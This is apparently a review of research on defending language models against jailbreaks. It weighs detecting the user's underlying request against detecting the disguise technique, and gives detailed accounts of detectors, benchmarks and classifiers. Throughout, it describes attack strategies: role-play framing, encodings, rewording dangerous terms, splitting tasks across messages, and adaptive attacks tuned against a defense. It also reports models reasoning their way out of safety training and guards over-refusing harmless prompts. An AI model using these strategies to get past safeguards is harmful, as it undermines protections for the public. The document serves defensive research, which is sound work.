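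The full framework's figures probably overstate its performance somewhat, because they come from the best of several settings, apparently chosen on the same test prompts. Retrieving seven examples instead of five raised the attack success rate to 9.10% and the false alarm rate to 10.21%. The rates also depended on the model used, and with Llama 3.1 8B they were 25.93% and 17.17%.

Xiang and colleagues concede that the framework can't defend against strategies missing from its database. A developer who chose to judge the underlying request because techniques are unlimited would still have to maintain a list of them.

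### Reasoning over a written policy

A model that reasons before answering could both recover the underlying request and judge it. In deliberative alignment, a method that Guan, Joglekar and colleagues developed at OpenAI, the model reasons over a written safety policy before it replies. In principle, it can decode a message or notice that a film scene contains working instructions, then compare the recovered request with the policy, so nobody has to anticipate the particular disguise.

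Researchers are still developing this approach. *STAR-S* (2026) describes training a model in repeated rounds on its own reasoning about safety rules, using 5,000 examples from *WildTeaming at Scale*'s training set. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) looks in the base model for the source of remaining unsafe behavior.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that models trained on harmless math or coding problems can also reason themselves out of their safety training. All 313 test requests were unambiguously harmful, so this was a failure of judgment, and a better account of what the user wanted would not have fixed it.

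### How accurately a defense finds the request

Papers on these defenses usually report whether an attack was blocked, which is little evidence of whether the defense identified the underlying request. *Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately.

The SENTINEL defense compares the prompt with the answer as the model writes it. A role-play prompt may contain hundreds of words about a character, but the answer will mostly concern the harmful task, so the parts of the prompt that best match the answer should be the request. SENTINEL scores each token in the prompt and the answer by how well the text around it matches the other, then keeps the high-scoring tokens from both and discards the rest. It then measures how far the remaining text lies along the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified, and stops the answer if the value is too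 high.

Chen and colleagues measure recovery by labeling the tokens in each jailbreak that belong to the original request. Their Intent Preservation Score is the probability that a randomly chosen request token outranks a randomly chosen token from the rest of the prompt. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. SENTINEL often scored close to 1 on three kinds of attack, and the model was more likely to refuse when the score was high.

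They then had an attacker with full access to Vicuna-7B search for additions to the prompt that would push the request tokens down the ranking. The first version only forced the model to begin its answer agreeably. Recovery scores fell to between 0.14 and 0.32, but only 3% to 7% of attacks succeeded because the answers were often gibberish or off topic. The second version also forced the answer to stay on the harmful topic. Recovery rose to about 0.95, and again roughly 5% of attacks succeeded.

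This result supports the argument that an attacker can't both hide the goal and get useful help. It also confirms that blocking differs from recovery, since the first attack defeated recovery and still mostly failed. The score works only when the words of the request appear in the prompt, so it can't measure recovery from a cipher. Finding the right words also doesn't prove that they were understood.

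SENTINEL kept attack success below 8% across seven attacks and four small, fairly old models. With it, the models refused between 21% and 34% of harmless questions that sound borderline, compared with between 2% and 16% without it. Extracting the request doesn't make it easier to decide whether a borderline request is acceptable, and a few words taken out of context may look worse than the original question.

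### Attacks on the recovery step

Yin and colleagues argue that recovering the underlying request gives attackers a new target. Role-play and misdirection are meant to change how a model interprets a prompt, so they can also mislead a model used to recover the request from that prompt.

Their alternative, DoubtProbe, treats a failed recovery as a warning. One model call turns the prompt into a structured summary, another rebuilds the prompt from the summary alone, and a third compares the rebuilt prompt with the original. If a harmful request is scattered through a piece of code, the summary may describe only a programming exercise, and the rebuilt prompt will lack much of what the original contained. The third call detects this loss without anyone having to work out the hidden request. A short proof shows that if two prompts produce the same summary but only one contains some harmful detail,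 no method that uses only the summary can reliably restore that detail. A separate check looks for harmful meaning in the original prompt, and the system blocks the prompt if either check fails.

A test on Qwen2.5-72B compared DoubtProbe with SelfDefend, a defense in which a second model identifies the user's intent. On prompts that hide a request inside a Python data structure, attacks succeeded 96.9% of the time with no defense, 59.8% against SelfDefend and 0.2% against DoubtProbe. SelfDefend's second model failed to identify the intent behind most of these prompts.

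On a set of persona-based role-play prompts, however, comparing the original prompt with the rebuilt one barely helped, lowering the model's failure rate from 42.8% with no defense to 42.3%. A role-play is ordinary readable prose, so the summary preserves it. The check for harmful meaning alone lowered the rate to 32.6%, and the full system lowered it to 24.9%. An attacker that could keep testing new prompts against the full system succeeded on 22% of 100 goals. Most of the protection on role-play came from reading the prompt for harm, so DoubtProbe is better described as an addition to judging the request than a replacement for it. Its false alarm rate was about 2%, but neither of the two harmless test sets focused on innocent requests in code-like disguises, which seem the most likely to lose content in a summary.

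### Delay, and requests that aren't in the text

All of these methods also require extra computation on harmless prompts. Back-translation increased the average time for an ordinary prompt from about 42 seconds to 87 on Wang and colleagues' hardware. Stopping the second answer after 20 tokens, by which point a refusal is usually obvious, reduced this to 50 seconds. Yang and colleagues' decoder added only 38 milliseconds to a check that already took 333. DoubtProbe runs while the target model is writing its answer and holds the answer back until the checks finish, so users waited about 5% longer. Running the checks in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. A probe that detects harmfulness from activations would need much less.

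The underlying request is harder to judge when the prompt contains only part of it. An attacker can spread a task over several harmless messages, and a defense that checks one message at a time will correctly infer a harmless request from each one. Methods that check the answer have an advantage here, because the attacker benefits only if the pieces are combined somewhere. Chen and colleagues tested a related case in which a single prompt breaks the request into a puzzle. SENTINEL reduced the attack's success rate from 12–17% to 2–5%. The undefended rates were low partly because the small models tested had trouble solving the puzzle, and a stronger model would presumably solve it more often.

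Reading the answer doesn't help when the user's purpose is unknown. The student and the exam supervisor both ask for a cheating guide, and even a perfect recovery step would only return the words they typed. The developer would still have to decide whether to answer them.

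## The case for detecting the technique

A model already refuses most plain requests for a bomb recipe, so anyone who wants one has to change how they ask. That change may be easier to detect than the underlying request. A detector that recognizes a jailbreak persona or a block of Base64 doesn't need to determine the user's goal or check it against a list of forbidden ones, so it should also work for harms that nobody thought to list.

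Judging the request can fail badly even when the disguise is obvious. Llama Guard missed nearly all the Base64 prompts in the test by Yang and colleagues.

Some technique detectors learn from known attacks. *GLiGuard* (2026), for example, describes a guard model that sorts prompts into 11 jailbreak strategies. Others learn what harmless prompts look like and flag anything unusual, which could in principle catch new techniques too.

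### Why framing might reveal an attack

Farzam and colleagues make the most detailed case for this view. In their decision model, a new framing changes only the weights a language model puts on reward and penalty. The change in those weights must therefore be why the language model refuses a plain request for the exam-cheating guide but writes the film scene. They conclude that a detector should look at the framing.

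That doesn't quite follow, because whether a framing causes a jailbreak also depends on the goal. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the film script turned a refusal into compliance by halving the weight on harm. The request about preventing piracy has a usefulness of +3 and no harm, so its total is 3 with or without the script, and the model rightly complies either way. A framing detector must therefore also assume that attackers frame their requests in ways harmless users rarely do. Farzam and colleagues make this assumption, and their results depend heavily on it.

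### Separating framing from goal

To find the framing in a model's activations, they needed prompts that share a goal but differ in framing, and prompts that share a framing but differ in goal. They built GoalFrameBench, a set of 6,269 prompts, starting from PAIR jailbreaks (PAIR is the attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt) and harmless requests from existing safety benchmarks. GPT-4.1 rewrote each starting prompt up to ten times with a new goal and up to ten times with a new framing. In one framing, the model is a trusted advisor to a friend in difficulty, who wants to bribe a university official in one version and to buy software that disables antivirus programs in another. For the harmless half, they put harmless goals into the framings of harmful prompts. They also added each goal as a plain request.

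This gave them about 87,000 pairs of prompts with the same goal and different framings, and 89,000 with the same framing and different goals. They used the pairs to train ReDAct, a small neural network that reads the activations at one layer of a language model without changing the model. ReDAct turns each activation into two shorter lists of numbers, v_g for the goal and v_f for the framing. Training minimizes a loss with three terms:

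L = L_contrastive + λ_orth · L_orth + λ_recon · L_recon

The contrastive term makes prompts with the same framing similar in v_f, and prompts with the same goal similar in v_g. For a pair that shares a framing, it is:

−log[exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s_j/τ))]

Here s⁺ is the similarity of the pair's two framing lists, each s_j is the similarity to a prompt with a different framing, and τ is a constant set to 0.1. Suppose the pair has a similarity of 0.8 and the only other prompt has a similarity of 0.6. The fraction is e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁶), or about 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the other prompt were also at 0.8, the fraction would be one half and the loss would be 0.69. The loss is low only when prompts with the same framing are more similar to each other than to prompts with different framings, whatever their goals.

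The orthogonality term is the average of (v_g · v_f)², which penalizes the two lists for pointing the same way. The reconstruction term measures how well a second small network can rebuild the original activation from the two lists, which keeps ReDAct from discarding information. Farzam and colleagues set λ_recon to 1 and λ_orth to 0.5. They deliberately left some overlap between the lists, partly because a safety check might need information about how goal and framing interact.

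### Scoring a prompt by its framing

FrameShield, the detector itself, uses only v_f and works in four steps:

1. It collects v_f for about 1,200 harmless prompts and calculates their mean μ and their covariance, which describes how the numbers vary together.
2. It "whitens" the framing of each new prompt, z = W(v_f − μ). The matrix W rotates and rescales the numbers so that harmless prompts vary equally in every direction.
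3. It ignores the directions that account for 80% of the original variation among harmless prompts, and adds up the squares of z in the remaining directions. This residual is the score.
4. It flags the prompt if the score is above the 95th percentile for harmless prompts.

Harmless framings vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, so a shift that means little in one direction can be suspicious in another. If harmless prompts have a standard deviation of 0.1 in some direction, a prompt 0.5 away from the mean has z = 5 and adds z² = 25 to its score, while a harmless prompt adds 1 on average.

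At this threshold, about 5% of harmless prompts like those in the sample trigger false alarms, roughly 13 times the 0.38% that Cunningham and colleagues found limiting in practice.

One version of FrameShield reads the model's last layer. The other reads the layer in the second half of the model where scores differ most between 125 harmless and 125 harmful prompts. This table compares their accuracy on GoalFrameBench with that of JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads activations. In the last column, the harmless reference prompts came from different goal categories than the test prompts.

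| Model | JBShield | FrameShield, last layer | FrameShield, chosen layer | Chosen layer, new goal categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 82% | 76% | 83% |
| Llama 2 7B | 73% | 58% | 80% | 72% |
| Vicuna 7B | 60% | 67% | 81% | 73% |
| Vicuna 13B | 63% | 76% | 81% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 79% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 59% | 66% | 74% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 79% | 94% | 65% |
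| Qwen3 4B | 70% | 76% | 89% | 75% |

The chosen-layer version beat JBShield on all eight models, by between 1 and 28 percentage points. The last-layer version beat it on seven.

Accuracy combines missed attacks with false alarms, and the paper gives no separate false alarm rate, but it does report an F1 score. F1 equals 2c/(2c + e), where c is the share of all prompts that were attacks the detector caught and e is the share it got wrong. For the last-layer version on Llama 2, accuracy is 0.58 and F1 is 0.70, so e = 0.42 and c = 0.49. Out of every 100 prompts, then, the detector caught 49 attacks, correctly passed 9 harmless prompts and got 42 wrong. The same calculation for other models suggests that about half the test prompts were harmless. If so, the detector flagged about 41 of the 50 harmless prompts, a false alarm rate of around 80%.

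By this estimate, the last-layer version flagged about 65% of harmless prompts on Vicuna 7B, and JBShield flagged nearly half. The chosen-layer version did much better. It caught roughly nine in ten attacks on Qwen2.5 7B with few false alarms, but only about half on Llama 3.

A second comparison in the paper favors FrameShield even more, but the two accuracies apparently come from different mixes of prompts, so they don't show which detector is better. On the original PAIR jailbreaks, FrameShield's last-layer version has an accuracy of 96% with Llama 3, compared with 60% for Llama Guard. If every test prompt is an attack, an accuracy of a gives an F1 score of 2a/(1 + a). This formula gives 0.75 for Llama Guard, exactly the score reported. It gives 0.98 for FrameShield, but the paper reports 0.86, which fits a test where more than 80% of the prompts were harmless.

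### How much of the signal is framing

Farzam and colleagues checked the separation with η², the share of the variation in a list of numbers that a category explains. On Llama 3 8B, the separation is reasonable in the goal list, where the goal explains 37% of the variation and the framing explains 18%. It is weaker in the framing list, which FrameShield uses, where the framing explains 22% and the goal explains 18%.

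The gap is a little wider on Qwen3 4B, at 0.29 and 0.20. For Mistral 7B, the paper reports two conflicting sets of values, and in one of them the goal explains slightly more of the framing list than framing does. Some of this association could be due to chance. Sorting 6,000 prompts at random into 1,000 groups would explain about 0.17 of the variation on average. Farzam and colleagues don't say how many distinct framings they counted, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.22 is due to chance.

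The harmless prompts in GoalFrameBench raise a larger problem. Many of them reuse the framings of harmful prompts, so the benchmark has film scripts about cheating and film scripts about preventing piracy. A detector that used only the framing would give both scripts the same score. FrameShield distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts to some extent, so it must also be using something else. This could be information about the goal that remains in v_f, or differences in wording that GPT-4.1 introduced when it rewrote the prompts. If the first explanation is right, FrameShield is partly a detector of harmful goals.

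Farzam and colleagues tested the claim that FrameShield generalizes to unseen goals "for free" because it relies only on framing. They divided GoalFrameBench by goal category, such as fraud or misinformation, then built the harmless reference set from some categories and tested on others. Average accuracy for the chosen-layer version fell from 81% to 74%, with large drops on Qwen2.5 7B and Vicuna 13B and gains on three models. Average accuracy for the last-layer version hardly changed, from 73% to 72%.

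The paper describes holding out categories only from the reference set. ReDAct had apparently trained on all of GoalFrameBench, including harmful prompts from the categories that were supposed to be new. A proper test would exclude those goals from both ReDAct's training and the choice of layer. The results suggest that harmless prompts on one set of topics can serve as a reference for other topics, at least on some models, but they don't establish that the detector works for goals that weren't used to develop it.

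### Requiring both signals

JBShield looks for a harmful goal and a jailbreak technique together. It finds a direction for each by comparing sets of prompts:

- The "toxic" direction comes from the differences between harmful and harmless requests.
- The "jailbreak" direction comes from the differences between disguised harmful requests and plain ones.

JBShield scores how closely a new prompt's activations match each direction (s_t and s_j). It flags the prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds.

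This is a sensible way to avoid blocking harmless film scripts. In theory, a plain request for the cheating guide activates only the toxic concept, and the model can refuse it without help. A film scene about preventing piracy activates only the jailbreak concept, so JBShield lets it through. The film scene about cheating activates both concepts, so JBShield flags it.

JBShield can also alter the activations of a flagged prompt, strengthening the toxic concept and weakening the jailbreak concept so that the model is more likely to refuse. *JBShield* (2025) reports average attack success rates of 12% and 13% when one or the other change is left out, so the two seem to matter about equally.

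In *HE-Guardrail*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested JBShield on Llama 3 8B as part of a system that checks encrypted prompts. Encryption made little difference, since their guards made the same decision as the ordinary versions 99.7% of the time. JBShield flagged only one of 1,805 harmless prompts, including 1,000 from a benchmark designed to provoke over-refusal. But it also let through 77% of attack prompts, averaged over six types of attack, and 95% of the handwritten jailbreaks. Its low false alarm rate is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, because it rarely flagged anything.

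Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, report a very different result for the same model, with JBShield detecting 91% of a sample of handwritten jailbreaks. The results probably differ because of calibration. JBShield normally uses about 30 examples of each type of attack to choose a layer and a jailbreak direction for that type, while Min and colleagues used one fixed layer and one pair of thresholds. If so, JBShield works well mainly when the defender already knows which technique to expect.

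Derya and Sunar also found that requiring both signals is a weakness against attackers who know how the defense works. Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), needs no examples of jailbreaks. It measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and at each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. From 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, all plain, RTV learns the usual values for each group and how they vary together. The score for a new prompt x is its distance to the nearer group:

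M(x) = min(d₊(x), d₋(x))

Here d₊ is the distance to the harmless group and d₋ the distance to the harmful group, each adjusted for how much that group normally varies. RTV flags the prompt if M(x) is above the 95th percentile for the plain prompts. A plain bomb request passes this check because it resembles other plain harmful requests, and the model can then refuse it. A disguised request often resembles neither group, because the technique has weakened the refusal signal without making the prompt look harmless throughout the model.

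RTV caught all 50 prompts in Base64, all 50 in Zulu and 96% of the handwritten jailbreaks. It caught 72% of the prompts from AutoDAN, an automated search for readable jailbreaks, and 58% of those from PAIR. JBShield, which had examples of each attack to learn from, caught 97% of the AutoDAN prompts and 77% of the PAIR prompts. Attackers with full knowledge of RTV succeeded on 7% of requests. All of these tests used one model, Llama 3 8B.

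The attacks RTV detects most easily are thus among the hardest for a guard that judges the request. Llama Guard can't read Base64, but RTV can detect it because it looks nothing like an ordinary prompt. PAIR, by contrast, writes fluent, plausible prose that is hard to distinguish from harmless prompts by form alone. Derya and Sunar suggest combining detectors like theirs with analysis of the prompt's meaning.

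### Prompt Guard

Meta's Prompt Guard is a technique detector that developers can download and run in front of a chatbot. It is a small classifier, separate from Llama Guard, that looks for attempts to override a model's instructions. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, Meta's description of the current version, says it does this "regardless of whether the prompt is potentially harmful". It should therefore flag an order to ignore all previous instructions and write a poem as malicious, but not a plain request for a bomb recipe or a prompt that uses a film scene and never mentions the model's rules.

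This narrow definition avoids many of FrameShield's difficulties. Someone writing a screenplay has no reason to tell the model to forget its instructions, so the detector can look for that without flagging fiction in general. But the detector misses jailbreaks that rely on a good story. Meta presents Prompt Guard as an addition to guards that check for harmful content.

The original model raised more false alarms on unfamiliar data. Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024) reports a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on prompts from the same sources as the training data, 3.9% on prompts from a new source and 5.3% when Meta translated the new prompts into eight other languages. For the second version, Meta dropped a category for text that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions, which had proved too broad. It also changed the training to penalize overconfidence on harmless prompts. On a private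 benchmark with data from new sources, and with false alarms held at 1%, the larger new model caught 97.5% of attacks and the old one caught 21.2%. A smaller version caught 88.7% and took about a fifth of the time. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends that developers switch to the new models.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) tested a set of harmless prompts and found false alarm rates of 0.6% for Prompt Guard, which detects the technique, and 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, which checks the content. Both rates are low, but detecting the technique had no advantage on these prompts.

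Meta also argues that a technique detector is useful alongside a model's own refusals, because an attack has to get past both, and prompts elaborate enough to defeat the model's training tend to be easier for a small classifier to spot. This is plausible for a long persona prompt that orders the model to ignore every rule. PAIR's prompts are a counterexample, at least for RTV, because they can defeat a model's training and still be hard to detect.

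### Harmless users who write fiction

Novelists write about crimes, teachers ask chatbots to play historical figures, and programmers paste in Base64 all day. A technique is evidence of an attack only if attackers use it more often than everyone else does. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds of an attack given the technique = odds of an attack × (share of attacks using it / share of harmless prompts using it)

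Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, that 80% of attacks use role-play and that 4% of harmless prompts do. Role-play multiplies the odds of an attack by 20, but the chance that a role-play prompt is an attack is still only about 2%. Now suppose that 10% of attacks contain a machine-generated string of gibberish, compared with one harmless prompt in 100,000. Gibberish multiplies the odds by 10,000, so the chance that a prompt containing it is an attack is about 91%. These invented numbers show why a detector can safely block every prompt that uses certain techniques, but not every prompt that uses role-play.

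Even a good detector's alarms are mostly false when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that matched the benchmark results of the larger Prompt Guard 2 model would raise about ten false alarms for every attack it caught.

Few studies have directly measured false alarms on harmless prompts that use a technique, and the results are not encouraging. Xiang and colleagues' simple strategy matcher flagged 36% of a harmless set that included such prompts. On GoalFrameBench, where many of the harmless prompts are film scripts and role-plays, estimated false-alarm rates for FrameShield and JBShield range from a few percent to about 80%. Min and colleagues measured a rate of 0.06% for JBShield, but on ordinary instructions and borderline-sounding questions. Derya and Sunar used only plain instructions as harmless prompts for RTV. Neither result is much evidence of how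 often these detectors would flag a novelist's or programmer's harmless prompts.

Researchers have better data on a related problem, harmless questions that contain alarming words. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, set eight detectors to flag about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts and then tested them on such questions. False alarm rates ranged from 2% to 55%. SelfDefend, which judges the user's intent, had the highest rate, while a detector based on the refusal direction flagged 6%. So when a harmless user chooses alarming words but doesn't disguise the request, looking for signs of a jailbreak can cause fewer false alarms than judging the request itself.

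The lowest false alarm rate, 2%, came from the researchers' own detector, which also caught 95% of attacks. It compares a prompt at every layer with a set of known harmless and harmful prompts. A jailbreak tends to start close to the harmful prompts and move toward the harmless ones in later layers. A quarter of the harmless reference prompts contained alarming words, which presumably helped. When the researchers gave the other detectors similar examples, their false alarms fell, but most of them also caught fewer attacks. One detector's false alarm rate fell from 3% to 1%, while its detection rate fell from 73% to 41%.

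False alarms do less damage if a flag leads to a closer look instead of a refusal. A lightweight detector that flags 5% of harmless prompts could send them to a slower model that checks whether the request is harmful, and most of the novelists would notice only a short delay. But the slower model would have to detect harmful goals, so the system as a whole would then depend on what the attacker wants.

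## The case that technique and goal cannot be fully separated

In the film-scene version of the exam-cheating request, a friend explains how to use cheating software. A model could write that scene well without giving anybody a way to cheat, because the software exists only in the film. So it is hard to tell from the prompt alone whether the goal is a cheating guide or a scene that mentions one.

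On this view, describing a jailbreak as a technique plus a goal is a useful simplification, but it fails in the cases that are hardest for safeguards to handle. If nobody can reliably infer the goal from the prompt, a safeguard should judge the response the model is about to give. Yuan and colleagues make a version of this argument when they criticize refusal training for teaching a model when to refuse rather than what counts as unsafe output.

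### Disguises that change the question

One disguised prompt in GoalFrameBench, which Farzam and colleagues built to separate goal from framing, shows how framing can change the request itself. The prompt tells a story about a friend who is tempted to buy software that disables antivirus programs, and asks for a message on the friend's behalf that explains the situation and seeks advice. The benchmark records the goal as developing such malware, the same goal it gives the undisguised prompt, but a model that followed the disguised prompt perfectly would write only the message.

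People attacking a real safeguard also change the question. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to try to get a guarded version of Claude to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. One common strategy in the highest-scoring reports was to reword a question until it looked innocent, for instance by replacing the name of a toxin with "protein". The researchers then ran a sample of the attackers' prompts on a model with no safety training to make it refuse, and only about 16% produced an answer that their grader counted as harmful. The researchers think the rate was low because the attackers had changed what the questions meant, though some prompts may only have been probing the system.

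Questions about history are harder to classify. Someone who asks how a group once made its bombs may be curious about the group or may want the recipe, and rewriting a request in the past tense is a known jailbreak technique. Yuan and colleagues count a request for a historical description of a bomb recipe as dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. The answer is easier to judge than the question, because a list of quantities and steps is a recipe even when it is written in the past tense, unlike an account of who used the bombs and when.

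### Grading answers against the original question

If a disguise can change the question, a grader has to check whether the answer serves the original goal. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, tested this with 200 harmful requests, five attacks and four models from 2023 and 2024. They sorted the answers into refusals, irrelevant answers, answers too vague to help, incorrect answers, and successes. One attack tended to turn requests about stealing sensitive information into requests about ordinary theft, and advice on ordinary theft counts as irrelevant here even though it is harmful.

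Their automatic grader compares each answer with an "anchored reference", which lists keywords from the original request and the steps and details that a complete answer would need. Five graduate students also judged the answers by majority vote. Averaging the reported rates over all the attacks and models gives:

| Grader | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Graduate students | 11% |
| Anchored reference | 10% |
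| Same grader without the reference | 19% |
| StrongREJECT | 21% |
| GPT-4 as judge | 39% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 70% |

StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues introduced in 2024, scores an answer on whether it refuses and on how specific and convincing it is. Its success rate was much closer to the students' than the GPT-4 judge's was, but it was still almost twice the students' rate. The anchored reference came closest, although methods with similar averages can still disagree about individual answers.

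These results only partly support the argument that disguises change the goal. Some attacks often produced irrelevant answers, but the most common problem among answers that weren't refusals was vagueness. These vague answers were on topic but gave the attacker too little to use.

Researchers call this loss of quality the "jailbreak tax". It is hard to measure for bomb recipes, since few graders can safely check whether one works. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nikolić and colleagues trained models to refuse questions with checkable answers, in subjects like biology and math. They then tested whether jailbreaks recovered the correct answers. *JailMeter* objects that these subjects may not represent real harmful requests.

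Cunningham and colleagues measured a similar loss on graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked plainly, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that scattered the question through other text and disguised the answer. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's ability to answer. An attacker could look for a disguise that lowers accuracy less. The technique therefore affects how much of the goal the attacker achieves, as well as whether the model refuses.

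### Removing the scenario from the question

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 18,000 question-and-answer pairs for *GuidedBench* and found that existing benchmarks included questions with a scenario built in. Such questions make part of the technique look like part of the goal, and an attack that adds a second scenario is then credited with the effect of both. *GuidedBench* excludes scenarios and translations from its questions and treats them as techniques to test.

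It also excludes questions that sound harmful only because of a word such as "illegally". For example, the answer to how to clear fingerprints illegally would be the same without that word. The researchers ended up with 200 questions from a pool of 1,823 and had to edit most of them.

*GuidedBench* scores answers to each question against a checklist, averaging 4.3 items, of the things and actions an attacker would need to learn about. The best of ten attacks scored about 30%, although success rates above 90% had been claimed for some of them elsewhere. The two figures measure different things, because an attack that obtains half the items for every question scores 50% on *GuidedBench*, while a yes-or-no grader might count every answer as a success.

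The checklists seem to catch changes of subject. Some answers misunderstood the question, such as those that gave advice on dismantling bombs in reply to a request to build one. StrongREJECT wrongly counted 39% of these answers as successes, compared with 7% for the checklist grader.

This editing shows that people can often separate a goal from its scenario by hand. But *GuidedBench* drops the dual-use questions that are hard to edit this way, so its results can't show whether the two-part description works for those questions.

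### Goals that fit only some framings

Farzam and colleagues accept that goals and framings are "not freely composable", because many combinations make no sense as a prompt. A framing may also have to change a lot to fit a new goal. In their data, the bribery and antivirus versions of the friend's story share the trusted advisor and the appeal to sympathy, but one is about a child's university place and the other is about a struggling business, and almost everything else differs too. If these still count as the same framing, then the framing is only a small part of the text a detector reads.

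They also conclude that ReDAct, their network for separating goal from framing, must leave some overlap between its goal list v_g and its framing list v_f. They argue that with no overlap, any goal would combine with any framing to give a sensible prompt. This doesn't follow, because their measure of overlap, the average of (v_g · v_f)², can be zero even when goal and framing depend on each other. For example, if v_g = (a, 0) and v_f = (0, b), where a describes the goal and b the framing, the product is a × 0 + 0 × b = 0 for every prompt, even if a and b always rise and fall together.

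The premise is true, but it shows only that goals and framings are correlated. Height and weight are also correlated, yet a doctor can record them separately. The correlation makes a detector harder to test, though. If most hospital stories in the training data contain questions about drugs, a detector may learn to treat a hospital setting as a sign of a drug question.

### Dual-use requests and safe-completions

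Dual-use requests are a stronger objection, because even perfectly separating technique from goal wouldn't help. When a student and an exam supervisor ask for the same cheating guide, neither uses a technique, so the developer has nothing to detect in the prompt.

OpenAI responded by making refusals depend less on the user's purpose. Its older policy required models to refuse any request that sought advice for wrongdoing or too closely resembled one that did. The new policy bases the decision on whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, a model may give a broad overview of how thieves steal cars, but not detailed instructions.

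Yuan and colleagues call the training method safe-completions. It first teaches the model to choose between a full answer, a limited answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each answer according to

r = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. With invented numbers, a complete set of bomb instructions might have h = 1 and s = 0, which gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe overview with h = 0.6 would earn 0.6. The model does best by giving as much help as the policy allows, and it can often do that without deciding who is asking.

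GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, withheld the numbers when asked the pyrotechnics question that o3 had answered in full. It suggested safety standards, manufacturers' data and a circuit template without values.

The best-controlled test compared two models that differed only in their safety training, one trained on safe completions and the other trained to refuse. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Between the released models, GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but those two models differed in many ways besides safety training.

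Failures also became less serious. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison, however, the safe-completion model gave unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal acts slightly more often.

These results are weak evidence about determined attackers, because the main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ordinary ChatGPT use, and nobody was searching for ways around the new training. Other researchers have taken up the general idea, but some keep more of the old approach. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, describes a method that keeps the boundary between refusing and complying and makes refusals more constructive.

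### Goals spread over a conversation

In Sharma and colleagues' program, some people attacked Claude by starting with innocent questions and gradually escalating, and others by splitting a harmful task into parts that looked harmless. In the notation X = S(G, F), none of those parts has the harmful goal G.

When an attacker splits a task across several messages, we can still separate technique from goal if we treat the conversation as a whole. Splitting the task is then part of the technique, and the goal is whatever the parts add up to. But a defense has to read the whole conversation to find that goal, and the early messages may show no sign of it. If the attacker starts a new conversation for each part, no single conversation contains the goal.

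Judging each answer separately doesn't solve this, because every answer may look as harmless as its question. Graders have the same problem. *JailMeter* reports that studies of multi-turn attacks generally judge only the last reply, and it does the same. That works when a conversation leads to one harmful answer, but it would miss an attack that collects useful parts across several replies.

A guard can still make a long task much harder by withholding some of the parts. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of 50 steps that must all succeed. They assume that a fully detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step and a half-detailed answer gives 50%. Their best attacker got full detail on six of the ten questions, which suggests an average chance per step of

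0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The chance of completing all 50 steps with an unguarded model is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. With the guard, it is 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million. The paper treats this as an illustration rather than an estimate, because real steps depend on each other and people can retry the ones that fail.

### Classifiers that check the answer

Sharma and colleagues' guards, called Constitutional Classifiers, combine a written list of topics with many styles of asking. The researchers made them in four steps:

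1. They wrote a "constitution" in plain language that lists restricted topics, such as purifying certain chemicals, and permitted ones, such as high-school chemistry.
2. A model trained only to be helpful wrote questions on these topics, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. They varied this material by translating it, paraphrasing it and applying known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination.
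4. They trained one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the answer as the model writes it.

The answer classifier predicts at every token whether the finished answer will be harmful and can stop the answer partway through. When a new danger appears, the developer can add it to the constitution as a topic and generate examples in all the existing styles.

An early classifier prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks. No reported jailbreak got it to answer all ten questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. But it also refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, reduced attack success from 86% to under 5% in automated tests. It added 0.38 percentage points to refusals on ordinary traffic and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Anthropic's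 *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on this generation of classifiers later turned up one universal jailbreak.

False positives affected chemists more than other users. The improved version wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general exam and 26% of those from a much harder graduate-level test. It blocked an extra 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry conversations. Dual-use content is most common in expert questions, so checking the answer has reduced the dual-use problem but not removed it.

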